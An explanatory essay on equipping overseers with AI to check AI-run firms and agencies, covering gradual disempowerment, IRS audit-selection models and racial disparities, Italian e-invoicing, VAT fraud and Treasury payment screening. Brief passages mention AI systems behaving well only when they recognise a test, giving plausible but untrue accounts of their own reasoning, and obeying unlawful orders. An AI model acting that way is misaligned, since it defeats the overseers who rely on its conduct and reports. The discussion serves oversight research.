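# AI for regulators, auditors and watchdogs as a check on AI-run firms and agencies

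## What the strategy is and how oversight works

Every large society has overseers, bodies whose job is to check what others do. Tax authorities examine returns, financial regulators inspect banks, auditors test company accounts, courts review the decisions of ministries, and newspapers and campaign groups investigate all of them. Overseers developed their methods for organisations in which people made the decisions, at human speed.

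Firms and public agencies now hand more of their decisions to AI systems, which set prices, grant loans and assess benefit claims. An AI-run actor is an organisation in which AI systems make or carry out a large share of the decisions. It can make decisions faster than inspectors can review them, and the inspectors may lack the expertise to judge the AI systems. One proposed answer is to give overseers AI too, such as models that pick out suspicious tax returns, software that reads a bank's records as they arrive, and tools that let a small newsroom search a million documents.

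Foundation models and AI agents matter both to watchdogs and to the AI-run organisations they oversee. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, trained on broad data, on which developers build many different products. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions with tools, such as sending messages or making payments, with limited human direction. Both definitions are close to those in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills's (2026) review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The user of an agent sets the goal, and the agent works out the means. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that this division causes much of the regulator's difficulty, because an agent's actions can surprise the firm that uses it, and the firm then has to answer for conduct it neither foresaw nor controlled.

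### Why institutions might stop answering to people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control slowly, without a hostile machine or a leap in capability, unlike in the best-known scenarios of AI catastrophe, where control is seized suddenly. It starts from the premise that economies and states broadly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them by being needed. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a firm needs workers and customers, so neither can neglect them for long. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence matters more than the first, and that people underrate it because they have never seen it absent.

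The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, which lives on oil or other outside revenue instead of taxing its citizens and can therefore ignore them more easily. Officials and soldiers also provide evidence, because they can refuse orders that an AI system built to obey would carry out. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a list of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, notes that South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024 and says they probably prevented something much worse.

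If AI systems replace people in most work, the state draws its revenue from AI profits, no official is left to stall an unlawful order, and the state risks less by ignoring its citizens. Competition drives the replacement, since a firm that insists on close human review falls behind one that does not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Elections and oversight boards may survive, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that they would do so only in form, losing control of the AI systems that carry out policy.

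This argument rests on incentives and historical analogy, and it does not measure how far the process has gone. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, also criticises it because every feedback loop it describes reinforces the trend. Societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise against it, and a forecast that leaves out this conflict fits poorly with the history of earlier technologies. Overseers are an obvious source of this resistance, provided they can keep up. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher quoted by the writer Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries at human speed will simply carry over to AI speed.

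### An AI watchdog for AI-run institutions

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest that laws could require human oversight of critical decisions or limit what AI systems may do alone, but they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because firms have more reason to get round a rule the more it costs them. They also suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep pace with the competition that is displacing people.

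AI for overseers applies a similar idea to existing bodies. Forethought wants legislators and judges to use AI more, auditors to have tools that can track what an automated government does, and software to report suspicious AI behaviour directly to courts or committees. Mills recommends that the FCA consider agentic supervision, in which AI agents would do parts of the supervisors' work.

The practical argument for using AI in oversight is speed. Human reviewers mostly work after the event, from material the firm supplies. Reed and colleagues warn that this kind of review can become a formality with autonomous AI, because few people have the expertise to understand the systems. They think reviewers need to observe an AI system while it runs, and perhaps have the authority to suspend it, which only automation makes feasible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency stops and rollbacks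 may fail against agents that act at superhuman speed and scale.

AI systems are easier to scrutinize than human officials in one way. Forethought points out that they create records as they work, which other AI systems can search, whereas an official's private reasoning leaves no trace. These records are less useful when they are the system's own explanations of itself. Reed and colleagues caution that a language model asked for its reasons produces a plausible account that may have no connection to the truth. A log of the payments it made and the files it opened is better evidence.

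Kulveit and colleagues, whose paper motivates the strategy, also raise the main doubt about it. Once AI has made an agency's decisions too complex for people to review, they write, any review "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". They also warn that using one institution to correct another can shift the burden onto the corrector. For instance, if the state supports people whom AI has put out of work, those people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. An AI watchdog could create a similar dependence. If a regulator's system clears one bank and condemns another, and nobody on the staff can explain why, the public depends on the regulator's AI instead of the banks'. Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI* (2025) adds that models with similar training data may share the same blind spots, and that managers may trust "AI-certified AI" without questioning how it was certified.

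An AI watchdog can restore human control or only replace one machine-run institution with another, depending on what people still do. A model extends investigators' reach if it points them to suspicious accounts and they then prove the case from documents a judge can read. But people lose control if the model selects the case, weighs the evidence and sets the fine while an official clicks "approve". Public agencies have already made wrongful decisions about people through automated systems.

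### Who the overseers are and what they can do

Overseers differ mostly in their legal powers. Regulators and tax authorities have the widest powers. They can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines, and in some sectors they can withdraw a licence. Georgetown Law (2024) lists the powers that agencies need over technology firms, including on-site inspections, regular submissions of information, duties on firms to create and store records, and the right to run experiments on a system with full access to it. The list also includes a ban on evading or corrupting such tests, which is sensible because a firm that recognises the tester can make its system behave well during the test.

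External auditors, usually private firms, examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on them. They cannot fine anyone, but their refusal to approve the accounts can deter lenders. Public audit bodies do similar work on government. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports to Congress, and inspectors general examine their own agencies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that both could audit the AI that agencies use, if they received investment in technical capacity. An agency's own reviewers are easier to find, but they may lack independence or share the blind spots of the team they review.

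Courts can overturn a decision and award damages, but only in cases that someone brings to them. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a court can verify that an AI-run agency produced its documentation and followed the specified procedures, but not that the documentation is accurate or the procedures were adequate.

Journalists and civil society groups have no power to compel anybody, so they rely on publishing what they find. *Radical Proposal*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports computer scientist Deb Raji's view that outside auditors, including campaign groups, reporters, law firms and academics, often bring the harms of algorithms to light. They seldom finish a case alone. For example, a newspaper might show that an algorithm treats some customers badly, a regulator then uses its powers to get the records, and a court decides whether any fine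 stands.

### The oversight chain

The oversight chain is the series of steps from information to consequences. For example, if an insurer's AI system wrongly refuses claims, the regulator must first get data on the claims, the refusals and the stated reasons. An analyst or a model may then detect a jump in refusals for one group of customers. The jump alone doesn't prove wrongdoing, so investigators request files and question staff to establish what happened and who was responsible. Officials then decide whether the conduct broke a rule. If it did, they impose a sanction, such as a fine or an order to repay customers. The insurer can appeal, and a tribunal can overturn the decision if it finds the evidence weak.

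People do most oversight work today. In British finance, according to Mills, firms interpret their obligations, assemble evidence, send in returns and answer follow-up questions, while supervisors compare the material with their expectations and decide whether to go further. AI's clearest gains are in detection, which consists largely of reading records in bulk. But the slowest step in the process still limits how many cases can be finished.

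If an authority receives 2,000 alerts a year and has the staff to investigate 200 cases, it can look into one alert in ten. If a new system raises the number of alerts to 200,000, the same staff can look into only one in a thousand. The extra alerts make a firm that breaks the rules more likely to be caught only if they help the staff choose better cases. If 40 of the 200 cases used to end in a proven violation, perfect selection could raise that number to 200, a fivefold gain. Better detection could not raise it any further.

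When AI speeds up one step of oversight, the next slowest step sets the limit. AI that drafts information requests and sorts evidence might let the same investigators handle 600 cases a year, but if the panel that decides those cases can hear only 300, only 300 will be decided. Mills argues more generally that agentic supervision depends less on technology alone than on how supervision adapts and how insight is "generated, triaged and acted upon".

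### When a penalty deters

No authority catches every offender, so overseers rely on the threat of punishment to restrain the rest. The economics of law enforcement puts the requirement in one line. A violation does not pay when

p × F > g

where p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and g is the gain from the violation. If a firm stands to gain £1m and runs a 2% chance of detection, the penalty must be above £50m to deter it. If the chance is 10%, a penalty above £10m is enough.

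Better detection can therefore substitute for a much larger fine. This is useful because statutes often cap fines, and a firm with £20m of assets cannot pay £50m, though it can pay a little over £10m. The condition is a simplification, because it assumes that a firm knows p and decides purely by calculation. Real managers may misjudge the odds, or fear bad publicity more than the fine.

More importantly for AI, p has to cover every step from detection to punishment. A system that spots half of all violations achieves little if investigators can follow up only one in a hundred of those it spots. The chance of punishment is then at most 0.5%, so the penalty for a £1m gain would have to exceed £200m to deter the violation.

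### Why most flags can be wrong

The effect of detection software's mistakes depends heavily on how common violations are. Suppose an authority receives 1,000,000 filings a year, and 1% of them are wrong. This share of actual violations is called the base rate. The authority's model catches 80% of the wrong filings, but it also flags 5% of the correct ones, which are called false positives.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
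|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong filings | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct filings | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the model's 57,500 flags, 8,000 are right, a precision of about 14%. Although the model's error rates sound respectable, about six in seven of its flags are wrong because correct filings outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. Even a small error rate on so many correct filings produces a large number of false flags.

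Investigators who can take 200 cases would find about 28 violations by choosing at random from the filings the model flags, compared with about 2 by choosing at random from all filings. But 28 out of 10,000 violations is a detection rate of roughly 0.28%, so the penalty would have to be about £360m to offset a gain of £1m. To raise the rate to 10%, the authority would have to carry out some 7,200 investigations a year.

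On these figures, money is better spent on reducing false positives than on catching more violations. A model that caught every wrong filing but still wrongly flagged 5% of the correct ones would raise precision only to about 17%. A model that still caught 80% of wrong filings but wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the correct ones would raise it to about 62%, and the same 200 investigations would then uncover about 124 violations. It would also wrongly flag about 44,500 fewer people and firms. Depending on the overseer's practice, a mistaken flag may have no consequences, lead to a letter, or cause the authority to hold back a refund before anyone has looked at the file.

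### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms for research inside AI companies that also help describe whether overseers are keeping up with AI-run firms and agencies. Oversight demand is the amount of oversight an activity needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between oversight demand and the oversight actually achieved. The gap is based on achieved oversight rather than capacity because an organisation that is able to check may still fail to, out of negligence or to save money.

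AI can raise or lower both the demand for oversight and the capacity for it. Demand rises when systems make more decisions per hour, when each decision carries higher stakes, or when the systems err more often than the people they replace, and it falls if they err less. Capacity grows with better tools, and because people can watch an AI agent continuously, which would be impractical and socially unacceptable with a human employee. It shrinks when people who no longer do the work lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes in it. Automating routine tasks can also free staff to do more checking, though Chan and colleagues note that the staff may spend the time on something else. In a public authority, the finance ministry may take the saving as a budget cut, which leaves the gap between demand and capacity unchanged.

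## Risk scores for choosing tax audits

Tax authorities receive millions of filings and have too few people to check them. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used a computer score to choose returns for audit since 1969. The design of the score affects who gets audited. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the IRS, without knowing anyone's race, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, largely because of the kind of error it had chosen to look for.

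### From tax return to audit

The tax authority starts by comparing the return with other records it has. The IRS receives wage reports from employers, and for people who claim credits for children, it also has birth records and state custody decisions. Software settles many simple conflicts without an audit, for example by correcting arithmetic or triggering a letter when two people claim the same child.

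A model gives each tax return a risk score. A supervised model learns from past returns with known audit results which combinations of entries tended to go with errors, and it scores new returns accordingly. The IRS's Discriminant Index Function, a score dating from 1969, works this way.

An unsupervised model is trained without audit results and flags unusual entries. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025), a review by the Treasury inspector general who audits the IRS, describes several such models. They estimate each line of a return from the other lines and raise the score as the reported figure moves away from the estimate. Suppose a decorator reports $90,000 of sales and $70,000 of car expenses, when similar businesses usually report about $8,000 of car expenses. The car line gets a high score, though the decorator may have a good explanation.

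Staff work down from the top of the ranking. Someone also has to decide which lines of a return to question, and IRS employees who did this by hand chose differently when given the same returns. A model now suggests three issues for each individual return, and the auditor can drop them or add others. IRS managers estimate that moving the 14 people who used to do this job into audit work could bring in about $26m of extra tax a year.

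Finally, the result of each audit should go back into the model. TIGTA found the IRS weak at this step. The IRS last ran the model for 2021 returns in February 2023, only four months after the earliest audits of those returns began, and audits of large businesses take more than a year on average. TIGTA accepted that results from those audits would come too late for the model, but pointed out that the IRS could still use closed cases to find out which of the model's suggestions were regularly unproductive.

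### Why some audits have to be random

An authority learns whether a return was wrong only if it audits that return, so when a model's scores decide who gets audited, they also determine what data the authority collects. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a model rates restaurants as risky and florists as safe. Auditors visit restaurants and find errors, which confirms the restaurants' rating. If florists then start hiding a quarter of their income, the audit data doesn't change, because nobody audits florists, and the model's precision may still look excellent.

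Random audits break this circle. If auditors check 500 florists chosen at random from 100,000 and find serious errors in 50 of the returns, the share of all florists' returns with serious errors is probably between 7% and 13%. The authority also gains 50 examples of florists' errors. And since any florist might be chosen, none can assume they won't be caught.

The IRS runs random audits through its National Research Program, which samples taxpayers from each of several categories and checks almost every line of their returns. Elzayn and colleagues count between 13,500 and 15,500 of these audits a year from 2010 to 2014, and they made up about 2% of all audits of 2014 returns. The share is small because the audits take a lot of auditors' time. Some also put honest people through a long examination that nothing on their return prompted.

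Even a random audit records only what the auditor finds. Elzayn and colleagues cite evidence that the mistakes in these audits are concentrated at the top of the income distribution. A model trained on the audits could therefore underestimate misreporting by the very rich.

The IRS has also tried using AI to choose the research sample itself. This can be sound, since a model might direct more audits to groups the authority knows little about. Statisticians can correct for the uneven selection by weighting each audited return by one divided by its chance of selection, provided every return has a known, nonzero chance. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS piloted its method without documenting key components and technical specifications, which an outsider would need in order to check the weights.

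### What the score should predict

Even with good training data, a tax agency still has to decide what the model should predict. Suppose taxpayer A has a 60% chance of owing another $2,000, and taxpayer B has a 20% chance of owing another $50,000. Ranking by likelihood puts A first, but ranking by expected amount puts B first, at $10,000 compared with $1,200 for A.

The cost of the audits complicates the choice. Elzayn and colleagues put the average staff cost of an audit at $23.09 for people who claim a tax credit for low earners, and at $369.70 if those people also have substantial business income. If A's case costs the lower amount and B's the higher, the comparison looks like this:

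| | Taxpayer A | Taxpayer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of owing more | 60% | 20% |
| Amount owed, if any | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected amount | $1,200 | $10,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $23 | $370 |
| Expected amount per dollar spent | $52 | $27 |

An authority that can open only one more case should choose B. But if it is short of money and has plenty of taxpayers like A, it should audit them instead, because the price of auditing B would pay for 16 such audits, with a total expected yield of $19,200. Both audits are worth far more than they cost, so an authority with enough staff would do both.

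The choice also affects honest taxpayers. Audits of people like B would find nothing 80% of the time, compared with 40% for people like A. The IRS calls this share the no-change rate and treats it as a key measure of how well it selects cases. A new selection model that the IRS piloted for individual returns produced more tax per hour of audit work but also a higher no-change rate, and TIGTA reported that managers had not decided whether to deploy it. Politics also limits the choice. A former Treasury secretary had told the IRS not to raise audit rates for households with incomes below $400,000, and its analysts acknowledged they would have to build this into the model.

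### How the objective produced a racial gap

Elzayn and colleagues had access to anonymised records of about 148 million individual returns for 2014, the results of 780,627 ordinary audits of those returns, and the results of 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

The IRS does not record race, so researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. The method starts with the odds that a person in the whole population is Black and multiplies them by three ratios, which measure how much more common the first name, the surname and the neighbourhood are among Black people than among others. About 12.2% of Americans are Black, so the starting odds are roughly 0.14 to 1. If the three ratios were 3, 2 and 4, the odds would rise to about 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77%. The calculation assumes that the three clues are unrelated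 among people of the same race, which is not quite true.

They then measured the gap in audit rates in two ways, the first giving too low a figure and the second too high. The first counts a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This blurs the groups together, which shrinks the measured gap to 0.81 percentage points (1.24% of Black taxpayers audited, against 0.43% of others). The second fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 1. It gives 1.34 points, which is too high, probably because the names and neighbourhoods that indicate race are also associated with low income, which can lead to audits for other reasons.

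The true gap lies between the two figures only if the errors run in these directions. To check, Treasury staff matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and the errors ran as expected. Results for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

Most of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-paid workers through the tax system. The IRS audited 1.45% of claimants and 0.31% of everyone else. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap. About 70% arises because the IRS audits Black claimants more often than other claimants, although other reasonable ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. The IRS audited about 3% of Black claimants and 1% of other claimants,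 and the difference remained when comparing claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different rules for choosing 1.45% of the claimants in the random audits, whose errors they knew. Some rules used a model's predictions, as a real tax authority would have to. Others assumed perfect knowledge of how much each claimant owed, as a benchmark.

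| How the audits are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest total underpayment, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest total underpayment, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Choosing audits to find all unpaid tax, rather than overclaimed credits, reverses the gap in audit rates. The main IRS program for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed credits, and simulating that rule produces audit rates close to the IRS's actual rates.

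The reversal happens because the two objectives lead to audits of different mistakes. Overclaimed credits often involve a child whom the claimant was not entitled to count, and the study estimates that about 27% of Black claimants make this error, compared with 16% of others. The rules may be part of the reason, because an unmarried person who helps to support a partner's child generally can't claim that child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. But the largest underpayments come from people who hide so much business income that they look poor enough for the credit, since there is a cap on the credit someone can overclaim but not on the income they can hide. The people who hide income in this way are disproportionately not Black.

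Prediction errors widened the gap further. It was nearly 2 points, but would have been about 1.1 if the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits. One possible reason is that the birth records the IRS uses are more likely to lack the father's details for children on Black taxpayers' returns, which could make a father's genuine claim look doubtful.

Another risk is that a model trained on the outcomes of EITC audits would partly learn to predict who does not answer letters. The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of EITC claimants by post and generally refuses the claim if the taxpayer does not reply. Silence does not prove that a claim was false, and Black taxpayers are less likely to reply.

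Ranking claimants by total underpayment would raise the cost of auditing them almost tenfold, and the share of audits that involve substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. In the simulations, the average audit would find about $10,200 instead of $6,000. Across the roughly 410,000 claimants the IRS audits at this rate, these averages imply about $1.7bn more in detected underpayment for around $130m more in staff costs, although the IRS would not collect all of the underpayment because of appeals and unpaid debts.

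Without extra money, the IRS could afford only about a tenth as many of these audits, and they would probably find less tax in total than the cheap ones do. However, when Elzayn and colleagues tested the new objective with the share of business cases held at its current level, the gap was still smaller than the actual one. The IRS could therefore reduce the disparity somewhat without a larger budget, and the law does not require it to prioritize overclaimed credits.

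### The models for large partnerships

The IRS has aimed its newer models at wealthier taxpayers. Since 2021 it has used an unsupervised model to find unusual returns among corporations with assets of $10m to $250m. Human reviewers, who do not see the scores, then decide which returns are high risk. TIGTA found that the IRS kept no specific data on the results of these audits. More generally, the agency could not show that its AI models chose cases better than the methods they replaced.

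The IRS's model for large partnerships has been tested more publicly. Partnerships pass their profits on to their partners, who may be other partnerships, so income can be hard to trace. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) describes the model's first full use. The model analysed 282,884 returns for 2021, from which the IRS identified 1,617 of the largest partnerships. Specialists helped narrow these down, and the IRS chose 82 for audit. By the end of 2025 it had closed 36 cases, 33 of them with no change to the return.

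That 92% no-change rate probably makes the model look worse than it is, because audits that find nothing tend to finish sooner. But even if every unfinished audit led to an adjustment, 40% of the 82 audits would have ended with no change. The no-change rate for audits of all partnerships that year was 47%, so the best possible result would be only modestly better, though the largest partnerships may also be the hardest to audit. No change can also mean that the auditors failed to trace the money through several layers of partners. An anomaly model cannot distinguish an honest partnership with an unusual structure from one that has hidden its income well, and these audits may not either.

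The IRS also ran the model only once, which left a gap that a tax adviser could have exploited. The model missed 2,204 qualifying returns filed after February 2023. TIGTA warned that partnerships whose financial year does not end in December could avoid this layer of review because they can file later than others. The IRS has agreed to run the model several times a year.

Meanwhile, the IRS used a much simpler check and wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets did not add up or did not match the previous year's. It received no answer from 163 and rejected the answers of another 182. It audited none of them over the discrepancies, partly because the legal deadline was approaching and partly because it needed the staff for the AI-selected cases.

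### What the IRS discloses about its AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of how widely the IRS uses AI. The agency listed 126 uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Part of the increase comes from late record-keeping, since 43 of the uses began before August 2022 but the IRS did not add them to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. But the IRS started 84 of the 126 in the three years to June 2025.

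Tax compliance and fraud detection accounted for 43 of the uses, and 18 of those were in operation. Most of them give a risk score or recommend an audit or investigation, and an official then decides whether to go ahead. Selection also relies on many older systems. The IRS has described having more than 100 business systems and 700 methods for choosing cases, according to *AI's potential to increase IRS audits raises expectations and fears*, a post on the blog Don't Mess With Taxes that draws on reporting by WIRED. The data company Palantir has built a tool to bring some of this selection work together.

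The IRS marked 65 of the 126 AI uses as too sensitive to publish or as research it did not have to report, so the public can learn about only some of them. Secrecy has a purpose in audit selection, because taxpayers who knew what raised their score could change their returns to lower it. But it also means outsiders can rarely check the models. Elzayn and colleagues could do so because the IRS shared confidential details of its selection process with members of their team.

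GAO found that the internal inventory was also incomplete, omitting several AI tools that the IRS's criminal investigators use to gather online information and build cases. Officials in the criminal investigation unit said that the federal rules on commercial tools had been unclear, and that they might also have left tools out to avoid revealing sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven more uses to the inventory. The Intercept (2026) reported that the unit has used a Palantir platform since 2018 to search and combine dozens of sensitive data sets.

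GAO also found problems in the existing entries. One covered a model that the IRS had built to choose returns for research audits and that two other divisions now use to choose ordinary audits. A model that suits one use may not suit the other, and GAO wanted separate entries so that the IRS could assess the risks of each. IRS officials disagreed, arguing that the uses had a similar goal.

Staff cuts threaten the supply of audit results used to train the models. Partnership audits fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). IRS officials told GAO that with fewer results they may be unable to train new models reliably, or to retrain existing ones when a change in tax law alters people's behavior.

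## Continuous checks on invoices, payments and public accounts

The IRS uses models to choose among tax returns filed months earlier, but some authorities now check each invoice or payment as it happens. US officials call the older practice of checking after payment "pay and chase", because the agency has to chase recipients for money it paid wrongly. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026) points out that recovering a payment can cost more than the payment was worth.

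Samples are also poor at finding rare faults. Suppose 100 of a ministry's 100,000 payments are fraudulent and an auditor examines 60 at random. The sample has about a 6% chance of including at least one fraud. Software can test all 100,000, but only for faults that show up in the data. A bill for advice that nobody gave will pass if its numbers, dates and bank account are in order.

Checking everything requires suitable records and laws as well as software. The records need fixed fields for the seller, buyer, amount and tax, and every database must use the same identifying numbers. The law must require firms to send the records promptly. A second record of the same event from someone with a different interest also helps, and value added tax (VAT) supplies one. A firm charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid to suppliers, and sends the difference to the state, so the seller gains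 by reporting too little VAT and the buyer gains by reporting too much.

### How Italian invoices pass through the tax authority

Italy made electronic invoices compulsory for most sales to businesses and consumers on 1 January 2019. According to Rödl's *Electronic Invoicing in Italy*, the seller signs the invoice digitally and sends it, within 12 days of the sale, to an exchange that the tax authority runs. The exchange checks the format and looks for missing entries, then delivers the invoice to the buyer.

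A business invoice that bypasses the exchange doesn't count for VAT, so a buyer who accepts one can't reclaim the tax. Buyers therefore have a reason to insist on a proper invoice, which spares the authority much of the enforcement work. Sellers who avoid the exchange risk fines of 90% to 180% of the VAT.

Clearance shows only that the invoice is complete, since the exchange can't check whether the goods exist. The tax authority looks for fraud afterwards by comparing the stored invoices with what firms declare and pay.

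Italy estimated that e-invoicing improved VAT compliance by about €2bn and brought in another €580m in direct taxes, according to VATupdate's *European Commission authorizes Italy to apply mandatory B2B e-invoicing* (2021). The tax authority also recovered €945m in 2019 by identifying and stopping false VAT credits. The invoices exposed firms posing as regular exporters, which can buy without VAT up to a ceiling. These firms had declared more than €1.3bn in false ceilings.

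### Missing-trader fraud

The most expensive VAT frauds exploit the absence of VAT on sales between businesses in different EU countries. Suppose Alfa sells phones for 100 to Beta, which is in another EU country where VAT is 20%. Beta sells them to Gamma for 100 plus 20 in VAT, then disappears without paying the 20 to the state. Gamma has a valid invoice and reclaims 20, so the treasury loses 20. If Gamma sells the phones back to Alfa abroad, it charges no VAT and receives the 20 in cash.

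| Sale | Price | VAT charged | VAT the seller owes | VAT the seller pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfa to Beta | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beta to Gamma | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Gamma to Alfa | 100 | 0 | −20 (refund) | −20 (refund) |
| Total for the treasury | | | 0 | −20 |

The phones can then go through the same chain of sales again. Beta can even sell them below cost. If it charges 95 plus 19 in VAT, it takes in 114 for phones that cost it 100, and no honest dealer can match the price.

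An inspector who visits Gamma finds a real invoice, a real payment and real phones. Beta owes the missing VAT but files no return, so an authority that relies on periodic returns may notice only after Beta has gone. With live invoices, software can keep a running VAT balance for every firm. Beta's debt grows by 20 with each sale, and Beta has no VAT on purchases to offset it. If Beta is also a new company with sudden large sales, the authority can investigate within days and hold back Gamma's refund.

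Fraudsters can defeat simple matching by adding a company in the middle. For example, Beta charges Delta 20 in VAT and never pays it to the tax authority. Delta sells to Gamma for 101 plus 20.20 in VAT and pays the 0.20 it owes. Gamma's invoices match Delta's, and Delta's tax is in order. To find the fraud, the software has to trace the network of invoices between firms back from Gamma's refund to Beta's unpaid 20. It can also look for goods that return to the company they started from. But the pattern doesn't prove that Gamma took part, and the authority can refuse Gamma's deduction only if Gamma knew or should have known of the fraud.

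Missing traders also leave a trace in trade statistics, which can be used to test Italy's results. The exporting country records Alfa's sale, but Beta doesn't report the purchase, so recorded exports exceed recorded imports. Economists compared this gap before and after January 2019 for ordinary products and for products on which the buyer, not the seller, owes the VAT, which leaves a missing trader no VAT to steal. The gap shrank for ordinary products relative to the others, implying that cross-border fraud fell by €2.2bn to €2.6bn. An earlier version of the calculation gave only €0.6bn to €1bn, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The figures cover one year of the new system and don't show whether the fraudsters moved to other countries. Still, the exchange costs at most €20m a year to run, so it would be worthwhile even at the lowest estimate.

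### The EU's rules for 2030 and 2035

The EU is extending this kind of reporting through a package of laws called VAT in the Digital Age. *Council Directive (EU) 2025/516* (2025) puts the EU's VAT shortfall at €93bn in 2020 and missing-trader fraud at €40bn to €60bn. The package took effect on 14 April 2025, and digital reporting of cross-border trade begins on 1 July 2030, according to Bloomberg Tax's *European Commission Publishes Implementation Strategy for VAT in Digital Age Package* (2025).

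Firms will have to issue an electronic invoice within 10 days of a cross-border sale and report each transaction, including bank details, so that authorities can trace payments as well as goods. Buyers will also have to report, although a country may exempt them if other measures ensure that it receives sellers' data. Countries that already have their own systems, such as Italy, Poland and Spain, must align them with the EU standard by 1 January 2035, according to IBFD's *Digital VAT Reporting in the EU* (2025). That deadline could be postponed if a European Commission review finds shortcomings in the cross-border system.

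Reporting is compulsory for Alfa's sale to Beta but not for Beta's sale to Gamma, because the directive lets governments choose whether to require real-time reporting of domestic sales. A tax authority in a country without that requirement would learn that Beta had bought phones and would soon owe tax, but not who had bought them from Beta. Tracing the fraud to Gamma would still depend on slower returns and audits.

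### Screening payments before the money leaves

Do Not Pay is a US Treasury service that checks the people and firms an agency is about to pay against databases, such as those of people who have died and contractors who are debarred. The Treasury has also begun to screen the payment files that agencies send it. *Statement of Renata Miskell* (Miskell, 2026), the Treasury's testimony to Congress, lists the tests, which check whether the accounting codes are valid, the account has enough funds, the payee has died, the bank account belongs to the payee, and the tax number is valid.

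Most of these checks use matching rather than machine learning. The Treasury does use machine learning against cheque fraud, and Miskell reports that its efforts there prevented and recovered over $1.9bn in the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years combined.

Even simple matching needs a threshold. If a name alone counts as a match, the system will confuse two people called John Smith. If the name and Social Security number must both agree exactly, one typing error can let through a payment to a dead person. A risk score involves the same trade-off, since a lower cut-off stops more fraud but also holds up more legitimate payments.

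In the 2026 fiscal year the Treasury screened more than 1.1 billion payments worth about $3.7tn and returned about 13,500, worth $175m, because the payees appeared to be dead, according to *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026). That is about 12 payments per million, so very few living people can have had a payment held up in error. But the figures don't show how many of the 13,500 payees were alive, and a mistake could stop a pension that someone lives on. An earlier release, *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals*, counted 4,900 returns among 885 million payments. The Treasury therefore returned payments screened after that count about seven times as often as those before it, which could reflect better death records, a looser match or a different mix of payments.

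The Defense Department told the White House budget office that most of its Do Not Pay matches were false, for instance because a supplier's tax number was the same as a dead person's Social Security number. Contract terms required it to make almost all the other flagged payments. GAO warns that poorly standardised data also limits the use of AI to decide who is eligible for payments.

Matching payments against death records costs little compared with the improper payments it catches. GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026) reports that access to the full records helped to prevent, identify or recover $113.5m in its first year, at a cost of $4.6m. But dead payees are a small part of the problem. GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) puts agencies' estimates of improper payments for 2025 at $186bn, more than a thousand times the $175m returned in 2026. Agencies more often lack reliable information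 on people's income, work or medical condition, and no database records how many months a child has lived with a parent.

The Treasury's headline totals are hard to interpret. US Treasury's *Do Not Pay* reports $11.7bn in fraud and improper payments prevented, detected and recovered in 2025, compared with $652.7m prevented or recovered in 2023. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury has repeatedly changed its performance measures, and that only $45.8m of the 2023 total came from payments stopped or confirmed as improper in the Do Not Pay system itself. Of the 48 agencies that reported using the system in 2024, 15 said it was not effective for them. The share of federal programs with access then rose from about 4% to 99% in the 2026 fiscal year, and the checks on bank accounts and tax numbers became fully operational only on 30 September 2026.

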